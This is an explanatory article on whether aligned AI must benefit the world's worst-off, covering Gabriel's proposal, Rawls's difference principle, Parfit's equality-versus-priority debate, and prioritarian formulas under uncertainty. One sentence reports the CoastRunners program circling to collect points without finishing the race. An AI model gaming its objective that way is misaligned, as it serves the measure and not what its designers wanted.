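# Must value-aligned AI benefit the world's worst-off people? Egalitarian and prioritarian principles of justice for AI

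## What does it mean to require that AI benefit the worst-off?

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system act on a chosen set of values or principles, and not only on one user's instructions. It involves the technical problem of getting the system to follow those values reliably and the normative problem of deciding which values to choose. Many answers to the normative problem concern how a system should behave, for instance that it should be honest or refuse to help with crimes. Others concern who ends up better off because the system exists. A demanding answer of this second kind holds that AI is not value-aligned unless it benefits the people in the world whose lives go worst.

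The requirement that AI benefit the worst-off comes from Iason Gabriel, a political theorist and researcher at Google DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he suggested that people choosing principles for AI under fair conditions might settle on something like it. This is much weaker than arguing that AI must meet it.

### What AI could align with

Gabriel distinguishes a minimalist from a maximalist conception of alignment. A minimalist wants to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes. A maximalist wants AI to follow the correct or best scheme of values, across a whole society or the whole world. Gabriel thinks the minimalist's worry is sound, since a system that optimises for almost any single measure could harm people. But a system can be safe and reliable and still fall well short of what is best, which he described in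 a podcast interview as leaving value "on the table" (Future of Life Institute, *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment*, 2020). The demand that AI benefit the worst-off is maximalist, because a minimalist would have little objection to a medical chatbot that never gives dangerous advice but that only rich people can afford.

Gabriel considers six candidates for what a maximally aligned system should follow, and finds problems with the first five. A system that follows instructions may take them too literally. He gives the example of a program trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that follows the user's expressed intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend foolish or cruel things. A system could instead follow revealed preferences, meaning what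 people's behaviour shows they want. But people choose things that harm them, some want to harm others, and those who have known only hardship often come to want less than they could fairly claim. Gabriel takes the last point from the economist Amartya Sen. It implies that a system that learned from the choices of very poor people could end up treating them as people who need little.

Informed preferences, the ones a person would have if rational and well informed, are free of mistakes but can still be malicious. Gabriel is more favorable to the fifth candidate, a person's interests or well-being, because people disagree less about what makes a life go well (health, shelter, education, relationships) than about what counts as rational. Yet a system that promotes interests still needs a rule for cases where helping one person leaves another worse off. He therefore turns to the sixth candidate,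 values, under which the agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines it. Values can include a rule about distribution. One of his three examples of what such an agent might follow is the aggregate interest of everyone, weighted to give priority to the worst-off. The other two are an ideal of virtue and an ethic of mutual recognition and collective bonds, close to the African philosophy of Ubuntu.

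Gabriel does not recommend that engineers encode any one of the three. He doubts that any existing moral theory captures the whole truth, since each of the main Western ones either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some cases or leaves too much open. Even someone who found the true theory could not expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and argument, because people who think freely and carefully still reach different views about how to live. The philosopher John Rawls called this the fact of reasonable pluralism. Building one theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who reject it, which Gabriel regards as a form of domination.

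Designers cannot simply copy people's existing moral opinions. In the online Moral Machine experiment, millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare in an emergency. Gabriel and Ghazavi note in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) that respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of higher-status people. A system that learned its values from such answers would start out biased against the worst-off.

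Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles and considers three approaches. People could look for values that the world's moral traditions already share, with human rights as the leading example. They could combine individual views by voting or some other method of social choice. Or they could ask what everyone would agree to if nobody could favour themselves. The requirement to benefit the worst-off comes from this last approach, which Gabriel borrows from Rawls.

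### Two ideas from Rawls

Behind the veil of ignorance, people must agree on principles that will govern their society without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Rawls set out this device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as part of a thought experiment called the original position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that these people know general facts about psychology, economics and society, but not their own talents, wealth, religion or idea of a good life. Because nobody can tailor a principle to their own advantage, the fairness of the situation is supposed to carry over to whatever they choose. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pressed an old objection that a hypothetical agreement binds nobody. Rawls replied that the device creates no new obligations, but helps people work out what their convictions about justice already commit them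 to.

Rawls argued that the parties would first secure equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. They would also adopt the difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. The principle permits some inequality. Higher pay for surgeons, for example, is just if it leaves the least advantaged better off than any other arrangement would. The comparison is with every alternative economic system, so a small gain relative to today is not enough. Rawls meant the principle for the "basic structure", the major institutions that together shape people's life chances, such as the constitution, property law and the organisation of the economy. He did not write it for individual products or technologies, so applying it to AI needs its own defence.

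### The passage on the worst-off

Gabriel's suggestion takes up four sentences near the end of his discussion of the veil. He asks what principles people would choose to regulate AI if they did not know who they were or what they believed, and warns that the answer depends on the AI. People might choose different principles for a personal assistant, a company's consumer service, or a system that helps run hospitals and welfare offices. Some principles might still hold across most cases. People behind the veil would probably want AI to be safe and to avoid actions that benefit nobody. Gabriel adds, "somewhat more tentatively", that they might value human control. He then turns to distribution.

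The choosers, who do not know their wealth or social standing, "might oppose large gaps" between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out. Gabriel does not explain why, but presumably it is because any of them could turn out to be one of the losers. Opposing large gaps does not by itself require helping anyone, since making the people at the top worse off would also narrow a gap.

Gabriel partly addresses this in his next step. He writes that the worry about gaps would move the choosers towards egalitarian or prioritarian principles of justice. Egalitarians hold that it is bad or unjust in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, so they have a reason to help badly off people even without comparing them to anyone else. Gabriel does not choose between the two.

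Gabriel says a strong version of such principles would demand that AI bring about "the greatest benefit to the least well off". This is close to the difference principle, applied to AI instead of the basic structure of society. A weaker version could give extra weight to gains for the worst-off but still let a large enough gain to others outweigh them. Gabriel does not argue that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose the strong version.

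If the condition applies globally, Gabriel writes, AI has to benefit the worst-off people anywhere on Earth "before it could be said to be value-aligned". The least well off in a rich country may be people on low wages who own a phone, but worldwide they include many of the roughly two billion people without internet access, who may never use the system whose alignment is in question. Earlier in the paper, Gabriel explains that he thinks globally because advanced AI may be hard to divide up by country, much as the internet has kept certain design principles everywhere despite governments' efforts to shape it locally.

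The word "before" makes the benefit a necessary condition of alignment, but not a sufficient one. A system that helped the very poor while deceiving its users would still be misaligned.

Gabriel does not hold any of this very firmly. He hedges the passage with "may" and "might", and he does not repeat the condition in the paper's conclusion. In his own summary, *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (January 2020), he wrote only that people behind the veil would plausibly want AI's benefits to be "distributed widely", and he called every proposal in it tentative. He went further in the interview with the Future of Life Institute, saying that people reasoning as Rawls did might conclude that aligned AI works to the advantage of the least well off. But he called this a very substantive conception of alignment that "may or may not be the final outcome" of ideal international deliberation.

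Gabriel has continued to defend the procedure, arguing in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), a talk at Oxford, that AI should be aligned with whatever principles fair processes produce. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar point, drawing on the 2020 paper, and adds that the right principles may vary with local customs and the system's purpose. On this view, alignment includes benefiting the worst-off only if a fair process produces a principle that requires it.

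### How much benefit?

The second of the two key sentences in Gabriel's passage is weaker than the first. The first requires the greatest benefit to the least well off, and the second requires only that the worst-off benefit. On a charitable reading, the second follows from the first, because if AI has to do as much as possible for these people and can do something for them, it has to do something. But the first does not follow from the second, and someone who reads only the sentence about the world's worst-off people will think the requirement is much milder. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on justifying the metrics used in AI impact assessments, also moves from the stronger requirement to the weaker one. It quotes Rawls on the greatest benefit of the least-advantaged, then paraphrases him as allowing inequalities that are "of net benefit to the worst-off".

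The requirement can be read in three ways. If developers release design *d*, let *w(d)* be the well-being level of the worst-off people, a number that measures how well their lives go. Let *w(0)* be their level at the baseline, the situation we compare the system's effect with, such as a world without the system.

- No-harm reading: AI must not worsen the position of the worst-off, so *w(d)* ≥ *w(0)*.
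- Some-benefit reading: AI must improve their position, so *w(d)* > *w(0)*.
- Greatest-benefit reading: AI must improve their position as much as any feasible design could, so *w(d)* ≥ *w(d′)* for every feasible alternative *d′*, and *w(d)* > *w(0)*.

Suppose the baseline level is 20 and a company is planning a medical assistant. A subscription version that never reaches the poorest people leaves them at 20. A free version that runs on cheap phones brings them to 22, and a version built around the diseases and languages of the poorest regions brings them to 30. The subscription version satisfies only the no-harm reading. The free version also satisfies the some-benefit reading. Only the version for the poorest regions satisfies the greatest-benefit reading, even if the free version would have brought far larger gains to billions of other people.

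The hardest thing to accept about the greatest-benefit reading is its indifference to everyone but the worst-off, a problem that came up early. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) tries out Rawls's idea on an AI agent by modifying its utility function, the formula that scores possible outcomes, to focus on the humans who assign the least value to the course of events. It also observes that even the most progressive societies, which give extra help to their least well-off citizens, still help everybody else.

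The some-benefit reading has the opposite weakness, since a design that moved the worst-off from 20 to 20.01 would satisfy it. Anyone who holds it therefore needs to say how large a benefit must be to count. The no-harm and some-benefit readings also depend heavily on the baseline. If the poorest people's lives were going to improve anyway, a system that slowed the improvement could count as a benefit compared with their lives today and as a harm compared with their lives without the system. The greatest-benefit reading depends less on the baseline because it mainly compares designs with one another. But it requires a judgment about which designs are feasible, and a developer can exclude expensive designs by calling them impractical.

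Gabriel's most recent position is nearest to the some-benefit reading. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including AI. A token gain is not enough. In a world like the present one, "something significant is owed to all", and it has to be a good or service that a person is in a position to enjoy. This universal claim covers the worst-off without putting them first, although it is stronger where people's basic needs go unmet. It concerns what people who build and control technology owe to others, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not present it as a test of whether an AI system is aligned.

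## How do egalitarian and prioritarian principles differ?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined having two children, one healthy and happy and the other with a painful handicap. He could move to a city, where the disabled child could get special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. Nagel stipulated that the healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. In his 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit (1995) assigned numbers to how well off each child would be. In the city, the healthy child would be at 20 and the disabled child at 10. In the suburb, they would be at 25 and 9.

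A utilitarian wants the largest total of well-being and so moves to the suburb, where the children's levels add up to 34 instead of 30. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, even though the benefit would be smaller, and he called moving to the city an egalitarian decision. But a parent could choose the city for two different reasons. The parent might want a smaller gap between the children, which is 10 points in the city and 16 in the suburb. Or the parent might think that a gain matters more when it goes to a child whose life is going badly, a reason that would apply equally to an only child. People had often confused these reasons, and Parfit set out to separate them.

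### Believing in equality

Some egalitarians, whom Parfit calls telic, think that inequality in itself makes the world worse. A utilitarian can object to inequality because of its bad effects, such as envy, conflict and the power that some people gain over others. A telic egalitarian would object to it even without these effects.

Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality for some other moral reason, usually justice. For instance, people who produce something together may each have a claim to an equal share. Deontic egalitarians object to what somebody did, so they don't consider an inequality unjust if nobody could have prevented it. Many deontic views also apply only within one community. Parfit says this restriction is immensely important because the greatest inequalities are global. An egalitarian who objects only to inequality within each community may favor less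 global redistribution than a utilitarian would.

O'Neill argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that the most plausible egalitarian views do not fit neatly on either side of this division. He adds that we must explain why inequality is bad before we can settle which people an egalitarian principle covers.

Hardly anyone cares only about equality, since a pure egalitarian would have no reason to prefer a world where everyone does well to one where everyone does equally badly. Most egalitarians are pluralists, who also think it better if people are better off, and who weigh the two values against each other. Parfit's examples include three outcomes: everyone at 150; half at 199 and half at 200; and half at 101 and half at 200. A pure egalitarian ranks the first outcome highest and a utilitarian ranks it lowest. Most pluralists would put it in the middle, because they would accept a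 one-point gap to raise the average by 49.5 points, but not a 99-point gap to raise it by half a point. In harder cases they have no formula, and Parfit thinks they can only say that a particular balance seems right.

### Giving priority to the worse off

Parfit's alternative is prioritarianism, which he calls the Priority View and compares to breathing at altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. In the same way, a benefit to a badly off person has extra weight because of how badly off that person is in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is better off. Prioritarians do think it bad that some people are worse off, but because these people are worse off than they might have been, rather than worse off than others.

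Prioritarianism is easy to confuse with the utilitarian argument for giving money to the poor, which is that money usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. But the numbers here measure well-being, so going from 9 to 10 is by stipulation as large a benefit as going from 99 to 100. The prioritarian still says that the step from 9 to 10 matters more. A utilitarian would build an AI tutor for children without schools if they would learn the most from it, while a prioritarian might build it for them even if other children would learn somewhat more.

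The economist and philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism is a real alternative to utilitarianism. If gains to worse-off people matter more, he suggests, we could rescale well-being so that they count as bigger gains, and then add everything up as utilitarians do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the prioritarian reply that we should measure how well people's lives go independently of the moral ranking we hope to reach. Once we have fixed a plausible measure in this way, the two views can disagree about what to do.

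### The rules as formulas

Writing the principles down as rules shows how much they disagree. If people are ordered from the worst-off, with well-being *w₁*, to the best-off, with *wₙ*, the main rules in the literature rank outcomes as follows.

- Utilitarian sum: the highest *w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ* is best.
- Prioritarian sum: the highest *g(w₁)* + *g(w₂)* + … + *g(wₙ)* is best. The priority function *g* always rises, but by less and less (it is strictly increasing and strictly concave).
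- Maximin: the highest *w₁* is best, and no other number counts.
- Leximin: the highest *w₁* is best. If two outcomes tie, compare *w₂*, then *w₃*, and so on.
- Generalized Gini: the highest *k₁w₁* + *k₂w₂* + … + *kₙwₙ* is best, where the weights are positive and fall from *k₁* to *kₙ*. A person's weight depends on rank, whereas in the prioritarian sum it depends on level.
- Sufficientarianism: choose a threshold *t* that counts as enough. First add up *g*(*w*) for everyone, treating anyone above *t* as if they were at *t*. If two outcomes tie, add up plain well-being, treating anyone below *t* as if they were at *t*.

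Sufficientarianism comes in many versions, and this one gives absolute priority to people below the threshold while ignoring distribution above it.

Prioritarianism is a family of rules, one for each *g*. The standard choice, which Adler and Treich (2015) call the Atkinson form in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, is *g(w)* = *w*^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or the natural logarithm of *w* when γ = 1. The parameter γ (gamma) sets the strength of the priority. A small gain for a person at 10 counts twice as much as an equal gain for a person at 40 when γ = 0.5, four times as much when γ = 1, and 256 times as much when γ = 4. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, count this flexibility as an advantage, since a prioritarian can choose any degree of priority from nearly none, which is close to utilitarianism, to nearly absolute, which is close to leximin.

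The choice matters for Nagel's children. With the logarithm, the suburb is still better, because 25 × 9 is more than 20 × 10. The city is better only when γ is above about 1.9. Parfit warned that his figures suggest more precision than such comparisons can have, so the value 1.9 should not be taken too seriously. Still, a prioritarian can give the disabled child's gain more than twice as much weight per unit as the other child's and move to the suburb.

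### Four designs

Now suppose that the world's people fall into three equal groups, and that a developer can choose among four designs for a very widely used AI system. Design A brings large gains to everyone except the worst-off. Design B brings moderate gains to all three groups. Design C does slightly more than B for the worst-off, but leaves the other groups below where they started. Design D makes everyone as badly off as the worst-off already were. The last three columns give the prioritarian sum for one person from each group, and the scores are comparable only within a column. (Those for γ = 4 are multiplied by 100,000.)

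| | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Plain sum | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 40 | 90 | 140 | 37.9 | 10.49 | −33.9 |
| Design A | 10 | 60 | 130 | 200 | 44.6 | 11.26 | −33.5 |
| Design B | 20 | 50 | 100 | 170 | 43.1 | 11.51 | −4.5 |
| Design C | 22 | 35 | 60 | 117 | 36.7 | 10.74 | −4.1 |
| Design D | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 19.0 | 6.91 | −100.0 |

Design A has the largest unweighted sum. Maximin and leximin both favour C, where the worst-off reach 22. Equality alone favours D. The prioritarian choice depends on γ. It is A at 0.5, B at 1 and C at 4, switching from A to B at about 0.75 and from B to C at about 3.4.

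Other rules that favour the badly off are just as sensitive to their settings. A generalized Gini rule with weights of 3, 2 and 1 selects A. Raising the top weight from 3 to 6 selects B, and raising it to 40 selects C. A sufficientarian who sets the threshold at 10 selects A, because everyone has enough under every design and A has the largest total. A threshold of 20 selects B, which leaves the middle group at 50, and a threshold of 22 selects C, which leaves it at 35.

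The requirement that AI benefit the worst-off has three readings. All four designs meet the no-harm reading, even D, which leaves the worst-off at 10. Only B and C meet the some-benefit reading. If these four are the only feasible designs, only C meets the greatest-benefit reading, although its total is below the baseline.

So a mild prioritarian can prefer design A, which does nothing for the worst-off. Compared with B, A gives the worst-off group 10 points less, the middle group 10 more and the best-off group 30 more, and at γ = 0.5 the gains outweigh the loss. Even a prioritarian who uses the logarithm, and so rejects A, chooses B, which fails the greatest-benefit reading. Prioritarianism alone therefore does not entail the requirement. Someone arguing from "people behind the veil would choose prioritarian principles" to "AI must benefit the worst-off" must also show that those people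 would choose a steep enough *g*, or a rule with absolute priority. Pure egalitarianism does not entail the requirement either, since a pure egalitarian would choose D.

Rawls's difference principle looks like an extreme version of the Priority View, one that gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. But it is not obvious whether the principle allows Design A when the only alternative is no system at all, because the extra inequality in A neither helps nor harms the worst-off. Parfit found three incompatible answers to this kind of case in a single section of *A Theory of Justice*. In one passage, Rawls prefers equality unless both parties gain. A diagram shows the two outcomes as equally good. Rawls also calls the principle compatible with efficiency, which implies that the outcome with extra gains is better.

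Parfit thought the last answer was Rawls's real view, because people behind the veil would want to keep the extra gains in case they turned out to be the ones who got them. Leximin and every prioritarian view also support it, since two groups gain and nobody loses. So even if A is misaligned because it leaves out the worst-off, these principles don't imply that having no system would be better. Leximin and the steeper prioritarian sums rank A below B, but above having no system.

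Adler and Treich point out that the Atkinson form needs a ratio scale for well-being, meaning a scale with a real zero point. If we add 20 to every level in the example, all gains and losses stay the same size and the plain sum ranks the designs as before, but the logarithmic rule switches from B to A. A prioritarian who uses this formula must therefore defend both a value of γ and a view about what kind of life has zero well-being.

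### Three axioms

The example depends on particular numbers, but economists and philosophers also compare the rules by the general conditions, or axioms, that each one meets. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts the Pareto principle, that an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. They also usually accept anonymity, the principle that it does not matter which person is at which level. The rules differ in which of three further axioms they meet.

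According to the Pigou-Dalton axiom, taking some well-being from a better-off person and giving exactly that amount to a worse-off person makes the outcome better, provided the gap between them shrinks and nobody else is affected. Adler, who defends the axiom as a principle of distributive justice, traces it to the economists Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920. Moving 10 points in design B from the best-off to the worst-off gives (30, 50, 90). A utilitarian is indifferent because the total is still 170, but a prioritarian prefers the new distribution because *g* rises more steeply at 20 than at 100.

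Separability requires that the ranking of options not depend on people whom the choice does not affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how the generalized Gini rule violates this requirement. Able would be at 50 and Baker at 100 under one option, and at 54 and 90 under the other. Rick is at 70 either way. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, from worst off to best off, the options score 390 and 392, so the one that helps Able wins. If Rick is instead at 10 either way, the scores become 230 and 228, and the option that helps Baker wins. The ranking reverses, although nothing has changed for Able or Baker, because Able is no longer the worst off and a gain to Able now gets a smaller weight.

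Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after a small enough change in everyone's well-being. Leximin violates this requirement. It ranks design A above the baseline because the worst-off are at 10 under both and the middle group does better under A. But if A left the worst-off at 9.999, leximin would rank it below the baseline, no matter how much the other groups gained.

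| | Pigou-Dalton | Separability | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | No | Yes | Yes |
| Prioritarian sum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | No | No | Yes |
| Leximin | Yes | Yes | No |
| Generalized Gini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sufficientarianism | No | Yes | No |

Maximin fails Pigou-Dalton because it ignores transfers between people above the bottom. It also breaks the Pareto principle, since it ranks A, D and the baseline as equally good. Of the rules compared, only the prioritarian sum meets all three axioms. More generally, any ranking that depends only on well-being, respects Pareto and anonymity, and meets all three axioms must be a prioritarian sum for some *g*.

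That result is impressive, but it is only as persuasive as its axioms. The best-known argument for separability is that research into how well the ancient Egyptians lived should not affect a choice that makes no difference to them. The argument comes from an earlier book by Parfit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to this debate. Adler and Norheim add the practical advantage that an evaluator can ignore everyone a policy doesn't affect. This saves a great deal of work for a system that might reach billions of people.

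Continuity is closely related to the main objection to leximin and to the greatest-benefit reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man, Darsh, who has a serious chronic illness and also gets tension headaches. Many other people have the same illness but no headaches, so they are slightly better off. One pill could either stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Leximin requires giving the pill to Darsh, even if a thousand other people stay ill. In the four-design example, leximin would still rank C above B if C raised the worst-off to 20.01 instead of 22.

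This case is less of a problem for Rawls because, as Parfit notes, he applied the difference principle to a representative member of the worst-off group, so a single unlucky person cannot determine the result. But the exchange still looks poor in Design C, which gives a third of the world's people 2 more points each while leaving each person in the middle group with 15 fewer and each person in the best-off group with 40 fewer. Sufficientarians face a similar problem at their threshold, because the smallest gain to someone just below it outweighs any gain to people above it. A rule can break continuity without being so extreme, for example by using one prioritarian sum and settling exact ties with another. Philosophers have hardly explored such rules, and most people who find the Darsh case convincing would do better to choose a steep *g*.

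### Levelling down

Design D illustrates a different problem, which egalitarians face. D removes all inequality by taking 30 points from each person in the middle group and 80 from each person in the best-off group, and it benefits no one. If inequality is bad in itself, D must still be better than the baseline in at least one way. Parfit calls this the levelling down objection. Egalitarians would also have to say that if half the world were blind, blinding the other half would be in one way an improvement. A similar problem arises in machine learning when a developer equalises a system's accuracy across groups by making it less accurate for the group it serves best.

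Pluralist egalitarians reply that equality is not all that matters, so they can oppose D on balance. Parfit distinguishes strong egalitarians, who think that levelling down can sometimes make an outcome better overall, from moderates, who think it never does. He rejects some critics' assumption that moderates must give equality a trivial weight. If everyone starts at 100 and half of them rise to 101, 110 or 200, inequality grows only because the gains grow. The two "roughly march in step", so a moderate can always hold that the gains outweigh the inequality. The same moderate can give equality more than trivial weight by rejecting a move to half at 70 and half at 200, even though the worse-off would lose only 30, the better-off would gain 100, and average well-being would rise by 35.

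Whether the moderate position holds up depends partly on how we measure inequality. In *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, Gustafsson (2020) argues that on an additive measure the objection still limits how much weight pluralists can give to inequality. For example, suppose we measure inequality by adding up the gaps between every pair of people. Lifting one person in a million by one point then adds one point of well-being and 999,999 points of gap, so a moderate can count each point of gap as no more than about a millionth of a point of well-being. Inequality could still matter in total because there are so many pairs, but the moderate can't give it just any weight.

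*Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* holds that four claims cannot all be true: levelling down is impermissible, the standard pluralist theory is right, inequality has more than trivial importance, and the most plausible measures of its badness are correct. It proposes placing egalitarianism within a moral theory that does not judge acts by their outcomes alone. By contrast, Subramanian, in *Equality, Priority, and Distributional Judgements* (2021), thinks the objection is a problem only for pure telic egalitarians.

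Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, defends the uncomfortable implication that levelling down is good in one respect. He thinks the objection gets most of its force from a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse or better than another in any respect unless it is worse or better for someone. If the Slogan is true, levelling down is in no way good, but he argues that it is false. He gives the example of an afterlife in which the most evil murderers fare better than the most benign saints, and the saints do not know or do not mind. Many people think this would be unjust, and bad in that respect, even if it is worse for nobody.

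His other counterexample concerns future people. One generation can use up resources and have children now, or conserve resources and have children a few years later. The later children would be different people with better lives. Using up the resources seems worse, even though the children born now would otherwise never have existed and so cannot complain of being worse off.

Temkin therefore accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are. He does not want to blind anyone: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He also borrows an argument from the philosopher Ingmar Persson against prioritarians, who think an outcome improves more when a gain goes to a worse-off person than when an equal gain goes to a better-off person. Since the gains are equal, he argues, prioritarians too judge outcomes by something beyond how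 much people gain or lose.

Some philosophers have tried to show that prioritarianism itself favours levelling down. Persson observed that when the better-off lose, the benefits with the least moral value disappear, so the average moral value of the remaining benefits rises. Weber (2014), in *Prioritarianism*, answers that prioritarians care about the total, not the average. Levelling down might also raise people's average height, but that would not count in its favour for anyone who places no value on height. This reply seems right, because D scores below the baseline under every prioritarian sum, and the theory contains no separate value by which D does better.

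Parfit thought the objection had great force but was not decisive. Temkin's examples weaken the Slogan, but one can reject the Slogan and still find it hard to believe that D is good in any respect. Whether the objection succeeds makes little difference to the choice among AI designs. Prioritarians and moderate egalitarians both reject D on balance, and levelling down can never satisfy the some-benefit reading, because it benefits nobody. Only someone who thinks the no-harm reading is enough would have to permit D.

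### The Divided World

Levelling down counts against telic egalitarianism, and another of Parfit's examples, the Divided World, counts against the deontic kind. Suppose that nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic, and that the people on each side do not know the others exist. In one version, half the people have a well-being level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everyone has 140. Many people think the equal world is better, even though its average is lower.

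A telic egalitarian can say that the inequality is bad in itself. A deontic egalitarian cannot say this, because nobody created the gap or could have closed it, so nobody acted unjustly. A prioritarian can prefer the equal world without caring about the gap, because although half the people gain 40 and the other half lose 60, the gains go to people who are worse off. Parfit took this to show that the Priority View naturally covers everyone, whether or not they belong to the same community or have heard of each other. This makes the view a convenient basis for Gabriel's global condition.

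Whether a prioritarian prefers the equal world again depends on *g*. If *g* is the logarithm, the equal world is better only if everyone in it is above about 141, so a prioritarian who uses the logarithm would prefer the unequal world. In the 2000 reprint of the lecture, the level in the equal world was raised to 145, so the same prioritarian would prefer the equal world.

Egalitarians can resist the conclusion that they should switch to the Priority View. Subramanian argues that someone can still prefer the equal outcome in the example for egalitarian reasons, even though the two populations have no contact. How well off other people are also seems to matter in another example, where space travellers can steer an asteroid full of minerals to a planet whose inhabitants need it. In one version, everyone on other planets is much worse off than these inhabitants, and in the other, much better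 off. The inhabitants are at the same level and gain the same amount in both versions. Egalitarians think the travellers should be willing to sacrifice more when the inhabitants are the worst-off people in the universe.

Prioritarians deny this, because they accept separability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that they can instead explain the intuition by our regret that the asteroid cannot go to other planets when those are worse off. This reply is plausible, but the requirement that AI benefit the worst-off still fits prioritarianism awkwardly, because "the worst-off" identifies people by comparison with others. If everyone on Earth lived extremely well, some people would still be the worst-off, and a prioritarian would consider helping them less urgent than helping the poorest people now.

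### One ranking, two justifications

Despite these differences, egalitarians and prioritarians can rank outcomes the same way. According to the Decomposition Theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, any ranking that depends only on well-being and satisfies Pareto, anonymity, Pigou-Dalton and continuity can be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. Every prioritarian sum meets these conditions, so it can be written this way.

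The four designs show how this can work. For each design, we can find the level of well-being that would give the same logarithmic sum if everyone had it. For B this is 46.4, because 46.4 × 46.4 × 46.4 is about the same as 20 × 50 × 100. Three people at 46.4 have a total of 139.2, compared with B's total of 170. A prioritarian would therefore give up to 30.8 points of well-being to have the rest shared equally, and we can treat this amount as the measure of B's inequality. By the same method, A has an inequality of 71.8, C of 9.4 and D of zero. Subtracting inequality from the total gives 128.2 for A, 139.2 for B, 107.6 for C and 30 for D, which ranks the designs in the same order as the logarithmic sum.

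An egalitarian could reach this ranking by holding that total well-being is good and inequality is bad, without thinking that benefits to the worse off matter more. The two would still disagree about why D is worse than the baseline. The prioritarian would see only losses, while the egalitarian would see losses that outweigh a gain in equality. But a developer who followed either view would build design B.

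The theorem holds in only one direction, so it does not make the theories equivalent. If an egalitarian uses a generalized Gini rule, the ranking can depend on people whom the choice does not affect, and no *g* can reproduce that ranking. The rules also differ in new ways when nobody knows which outcome a design will produce.

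## What do these principles require when outcomes are uncertain?

Developers choose an AI system before they know whom it will help. An AI medical assistant may diagnose one patient correctly and mislead the next, and its developers can at best estimate how often each will happen. A rule that ranks known outcomes therefore cannot rank designs until we specify how to account for probability.

When outcomes are uncertain, utilitarians multiply the total well-being in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and add up the results. They get the same number if they first work out each person's expected well-being and then add those figures. Prioritarians get different answers depending on whether they apply the priority function *g* before or after averaging over the possible outcomes.

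### Before or after the coin lands

Let *p(s)* be the probability of a possible state of the world *s*, and let *wᵢ(s)* be person *i*'s well-being in that state.

- Ex post prioritarianism: the highest Σₛ *p(s)* Σᵢ *g(wᵢ(s))* is best. Apply *g* to the levels people could end up with, add these values within each state, and take the expected sum.
- Ex ante prioritarianism: the highest Σᵢ *g*(Σₛ *p(s)wᵢ(s)*) is best. Work out each person's expected well-being, apply *g* to that, and add.

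The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two with a case about Carlie and Dave. The choice is between a coin toss that puts one of them at 80 and the other at 20, and a certain 50 for each. Here *g* is the square root, which gives a mild priority (γ = 0.5).

Both people expect 50 from the toss, so an ex ante prioritarian gives both options the same score, √50 + √50, or about 14.14, and is indifferent. An ex post prioritarian scores the toss lower, at √80 + √20, or about 13.42, because one person will end up at 20 however the coin lands. The sure 50 each is therefore better. Any sure level above 45 each also beats the toss, because √45 + √45 is about 13.42 too. An ex post prioritarian would choose a sure 46 each, even though both people expect 4 points more from the toss. With a steeper *g*, they would give up more expected points to avoid the gamble. The break-even level falls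 to 40 with the logarithm and to about 25 with γ = 4.

A third rule averages the "equally distributed equivalents" of an option's possible outcomes. An outcome's equally distributed equivalent is the level that would be just as good as that outcome if everyone had it. The table adds two more options and shows, for each option and rule, the level that would be just as good as the option if everyone were certain to have it.

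| | Ex post | Ex ante | Equally distributed equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 50 for certain | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Carlie at 80 and Dave at 20 for certain | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| A coin toss decides who is at 80 and who is at 20 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| A coin toss puts both at 80 or both at 20 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

An ex ante prioritarian thinks tossing the coin fully makes up for the inequality that follows. An ex post prioritarian thinks it matters neither whether the coin is tossed nor whether Carlie and Dave share the same fate. The third rule penalizes inequality but not a risk that everyone shares. That seems attractive, but the rule violates separability under uncertainty, so its ranking can depend on people whom the choice is certain not to affect.

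### Why no prioritarian rule can have everything

Two principles about risk look hard to deny. State dominance holds that one option is better than another if its outcome would be better whatever happens. Ex ante Pareto holds that one option is better than another if it gives at least one person a better prospect and nobody a worse one. A prospect is usually assumed to be as good for a person as the well-being they can expect from it.

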